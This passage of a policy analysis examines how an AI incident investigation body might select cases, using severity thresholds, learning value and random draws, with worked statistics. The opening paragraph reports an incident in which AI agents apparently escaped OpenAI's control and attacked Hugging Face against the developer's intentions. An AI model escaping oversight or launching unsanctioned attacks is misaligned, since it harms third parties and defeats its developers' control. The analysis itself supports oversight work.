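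The Hugging Face breach shows how much the wording of selection rules matters. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, describes it as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. California's definition did not cover it. Under the escalation procedure, it might count as an emergency, because OpenAI could not stop agents it did not know had escaped. But IAPS dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's first evidence of the escape to 18 or 19 July. An assessor who considered only whether OpenAI had control by then might treat the breach as a near miss and issue an alert.

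Developers have argued for narrower reporting duties. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) that the law name reportable events exactly and leave most near misses to voluntary information sharing. The Forum argues that if companies had to report every oddity, officials would struggle to find the reports that mattered. It adds that officials may lack the staff to act on the reports they receive.

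The concern about staff is reasonable. A body that spent half a day on each of 600 reports would spend 300 working days on sorting before it investigated anything, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to do this sorting. But the Forum's argument is about reporting, and a body can accept many reports while investigating very few. Voluntary exchange would also leave gaps in the pool of reports. The Forum has piloted an exchange among its member companies, so an outside investigator would probably never hear about the near misses those companies discussed.

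### Taking the most severe cases first

The argument for a severity trigger combines several claims:

- Severe incidents do the most harm, so preventing a repeat is worth the most.
- A severe outcome is a sign of a serious fault.
- People act on the lessons of a disaster.
- A fixed trigger leaves companies and officials little room to interfere.
- Society owes an explanation to people who have suffered serious harm.

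The benefit of preventing a repeat depends on how likely the repeat is and how bad it would be. Suppose one fault has caused a single loss of €5 million and has a 2% chance of doing so again next year. Its expected cost for that year is €100,000. If a bookkeeping fault keeps taking €40 a month from each of 6,000 firms, it will cost almost €2.9 million over the same year. An investigator using a severity trigger based on single losses would select the first fault but not the second.

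Outcomes are also a poor guide to faults, because the harm a fault does often depends on luck. The same cargo door fault on the DC-10 killed nobody in 1972 and 346 people in 1974. A fault that kills one time in 50 will occur an average of 49 times without a death before the first fatal occurrence. A body could therefore decide whether to investigate an incident based on the harm it might have caused. But people can imagine almost any escape by an AI agent ending in catastrophe. To limit this, the body could count a near miss as severe only if one more failure would have led to severe harm.

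A disaster also does not guarantee that anyone will act on its lessons. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people in the deadliest US aviation disaster in more than two decades. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the NTSB rejected the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations. The FAA had not agreed to require a warning system that, according to the NTSB's chair, could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. Recommendations after minor accidents may do even worse, but there is no comparable figure for them, so we can't tell how much the severity of the crash helped.

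A fixed trigger for investigations protects an oversight body from interference only if the body has enough staff to take every case that qualifies. Neither the Chemical Safety Board nor the Cyber Safety Review Board took every case its rules required.

The duty to explain does not depend on how much investigators would learn, so it is the best reason to reserve some investigations for severe incidents. But the duty does not always require a full investigation. In the earlier ambulance example, an independent check of the supplier's account might give the family what it needed in a few weeks.

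### Choosing by expected learning

Choosing incidents by learning value works only if staff can tell in advance which ones will teach the most. The court in the learning-value model described earlier knows what it is uncertain about, but an investigator may have only a one-page report from a developer.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests a more visible sign. Before releasing a powerful AI system, its developer would write a structured argument that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to report it, and a government agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

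An event that contradicts a safety claim is a promising case to investigate, because people may have relied on the claim and may now need to change their decisions. Staff can also often spot the contradiction in a first report, before they know what caused the event. But developers would write the claims, and vague claims are hard to contradict. Ortega's proposal covers only extreme threats from publicly released systems. Unless lawmakers extended it, it would exclude the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal testing.

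Ortega's agency could compel developers to act on a finding, but a body that can only recommend should name the people who would use its findings before it starts an investigation. If staff also write down which decisions they expect the investigation to change, the body can check two years later whether those decisions changed. Without such checks, "learning value" could be applied as loosely as "importance" is at the US Supreme Court.

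An investigating body that favoured well-documented incidents would spend most of its time on developers that publish a lot, and secretive developers would face less scrutiny. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a project that used this selection rule. It collected 253 incidents involving AI agents, verified 244 and judged 199 suitable for reconstruction. The researchers sorted these into 38 classes and rebuilt at least one from each. They favoured the incidents with the most detailed sources, which makes sense if the aim is to reconstruct events.

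Covering every class would give every known kind of failure some chance of investigation. But a body that conducts 20 investigations a year would need almost two years to get through 38 classes, and new classes would appear in the meantime.

### Choosing by lot

A lottery gives every report the same chance of being chosen, so the selected cases resemble the pool on average without anyone having to judge which cases are typical. It does not make them representative of incidents missing from the pool.

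Developers can influence which reports go into a draw, even if the draw itself is fair. If a company adds 100 trivial reports to a pool of 600, the chance of drawing any one of the original reports falls by a seventh. Merging reports of the same fault would remove some of this padding. The body should also finalize the list before each draw and let outsiders watch.

A randomly drawn case may reveal a cause that nobody had thought to look for, which is unlikely if staff choose only the cases they already find interesting. However, most random cases will be minor. If 8 of 600 reports are severe, five draws have only about a 7% chance of including a severe one. A director who had used a quarter of the year's investigations on minor incidents would have to justify that choice if a death had gone uninvestigated.

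### A docket of 20 cases

A body can combine the three methods. Suppose it has 600 reports a year after merging those about the same fault, and can fully investigate 20. It reserves 8 places for a severity trigger, 7 for learning value and 5 for a random tier.

The body should draw the random tier from all 600 reports. If it first set aside the severe and instructive incidents, the sample would represent only the remaining reports. Because reports arrive throughout the year, the body could draw one from each successive batch of 120, about every ten weeks. Developers would have to preserve their logs until the draw. If the draw picks an incident that is already under investigation, that case counts in both parts of the docket and frees a place for another investigation.

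Under the severity trigger, the body should investigate every incident above the threshold, which makes the threshold hard to set. If an average of 8 incidents a year crossed it, independently of one another, more than 8 would cross it in about 40% of years. With a higher threshold that an average of 5 incidents crossed, this would happen in only 7% of years. AI incidents may come in clusters, as they did in 2026, so the real risk of exceeding 8 is probably higher. The body could take extra places from the learning part in a bad year and return unused places in a quiet one.

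For the 7 learning places, staff would draw up a shortlist, check that the evidence still existed and write down whose decisions each investigation might change. The board would choose from that list.

Suppose that exactly 8 incidents cross the threshold this year. The three parts of the docket then support different claims.

| Part of the docket | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
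|---|---|---|
| 8 severe incidents | Statements about all the severe incidents reported that year | Anything about milder incidents |
| 7 chosen for learning value | That a failure can happen, how it happened, and who else should check for it | How common the failure is |
| 5 drawn by lot | Rough estimates for all 600 reports | Precise shares, or the absence of a less common cause |

To estimate how common a cause is, the body should weight cases by their chance of selection, as described earlier, rather than add the three parts together. Suppose it finds weak containment in 6 of the severe incidents, 5 of those chosen for learning value and 1 of the random ones, none of which was severe. Adding these together would attribute 12 of 20 incidents, or 60%, to weak containment. A better estimate adds the 6 severe incidents to 20% of the other 592 reports, using the rate found in the random tier,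 for a total of about 124 of 600, or 21%.

The random tier gives the better estimate, but it is still extremely uncertain. One case out of five is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 72%, a range that includes the misleading 60%.

### How little five random cases can show

A small random tier is just as weak when it finds nothing. If a cause accounts for a share *p* of the pool, the chance that *n* random cases all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding no examples:

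upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five cases, the bound is 45%, so a body could find no examples of a cause behind almost half of the incidents in its pool.

| Random cases | Upper bound if none has the cause | Chance of finding a cause behind 10% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% |
| 60 | 5% | 99.8% |

Even if the body chose every case by lot, the bound would not fall below 14%. Brief reviews cover more cases with less work. If a full investigation takes 240 working days and a brief review takes four, the body can replace one full investigation with brief reviews of 60 randomly chosen reports. That leaves 19 full investigations, 4 of them chosen by lot. If 12 of the 60 reviews found weak containment, the estimate would again be 20%, but with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to rule out 60%.

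Shaffer Shane and colleagues divided their work in a similar way. They used all the incidents they found to measure trends, and kept manual review mainly for those with high scores or behaviour of particular interest. A random tier would instead select cases for review regardless of severity or interest.

Brief reviews will get some causes wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, an AI system's labels matched the researchers' own on the root cause in 55 of 72 incidents, or 76%. If brief reviews recognised a cause only 76% of the time it was present, finding no examples in 60 reviews would put the upper bound at about 6% instead of 5%. That increase is small compared with the precision lost by relying on five full investigations. To help detect frequent errors in the reviews, the body could draw its 4 random investigations from the 60 reports it had reviewed.

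A short check can also show that a full investigation is unnecessary. According to one headline in that project's collection, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Who makes the choice

Developers should not set the severity threshold, judge learning value or run the draw, as OpenAI's control over the scope of the Hugging Face investigation shows. A body that sets its own scope can avoid that problem, but if it has no legal powers, a company that cannot limit an investigation may refuse to cooperate. Staffing also involves a trade-off between independence and expertise, because many of the engineers who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. The body would lose less expertise by excluding these engineers from decisions about their former employers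 than by refusing to hire them.

Ministers have a democratic mandate and may know of threats that the body does not. They may also want to avoid an investigation of a company the government depends on, or of a department's own use of AI. England's health investigator has a safer arrangement than the Cyber Safety Review Board had, because ministers can add cases but do not choose the rest. Each case they add displaces another, so the law might limit ministers to two of the 20 and require them to publish their requests, though that limit could be too low in a year with three real emergencies.

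A minority of the body's members could have the power to force an investigation, as under the Supreme Court's rule of four. On a board of seven, three members might be enough. This would stop a majority with ties to industry from blocking an investigation of an awkward incident. But three members could also fill all seven learning places with cases that suited their own cause, so the board would need to cap forced cases at perhaps two a year.

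A body that runs its own tests has a conflict of interest when one goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute was open about the weaknesses of its July test, but it also chose which questions to study. Another country's AI institute could decide whether such an incident needs a full investigation and set the questions, while the body that ran the test does the technical work. This would take longer and require sharing sensitive material about hacking with outsiders. The testing body should also leave these incidents out of its statistics on developers, because it sees nearly everything that goes wrong in its own tests and far less of what goes wrong elsewhere.

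Publishing the selection criteria lets outsiders check whether the body follows them, but it also helps developers avoid investigation. If the body takes every incident with losses above €1 million, a company has a reason to value the losses at €900,000 or to report one failure as several. The body can reduce such avoidance by combining linked reports and counting potential harm. The random tier also helps because it can pick incidents below the threshold. A secret threshold would be harder to exploit at first, but developers could gradually infer it from the cases the body took, and the public could not tell whether the body was applying it fairly.

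Giving reasons for refusals would take a modest amount of staff time. If the body investigated 20 of 600 reports, it would refuse 580. At 20 minutes each, the explanations would take about 193 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. The body could use standard wording for minor incidents, which would leave more time for the serious ones.

Developers could also learn from these reasons. If the body often gave missing logs as its reason for refusing a case, a company with something to hide would see the advantage of deleting its logs. Missing logs should therefore count in favour of an investigation when the developer had a duty to keep them, even if the body can establish only why they disappeared.
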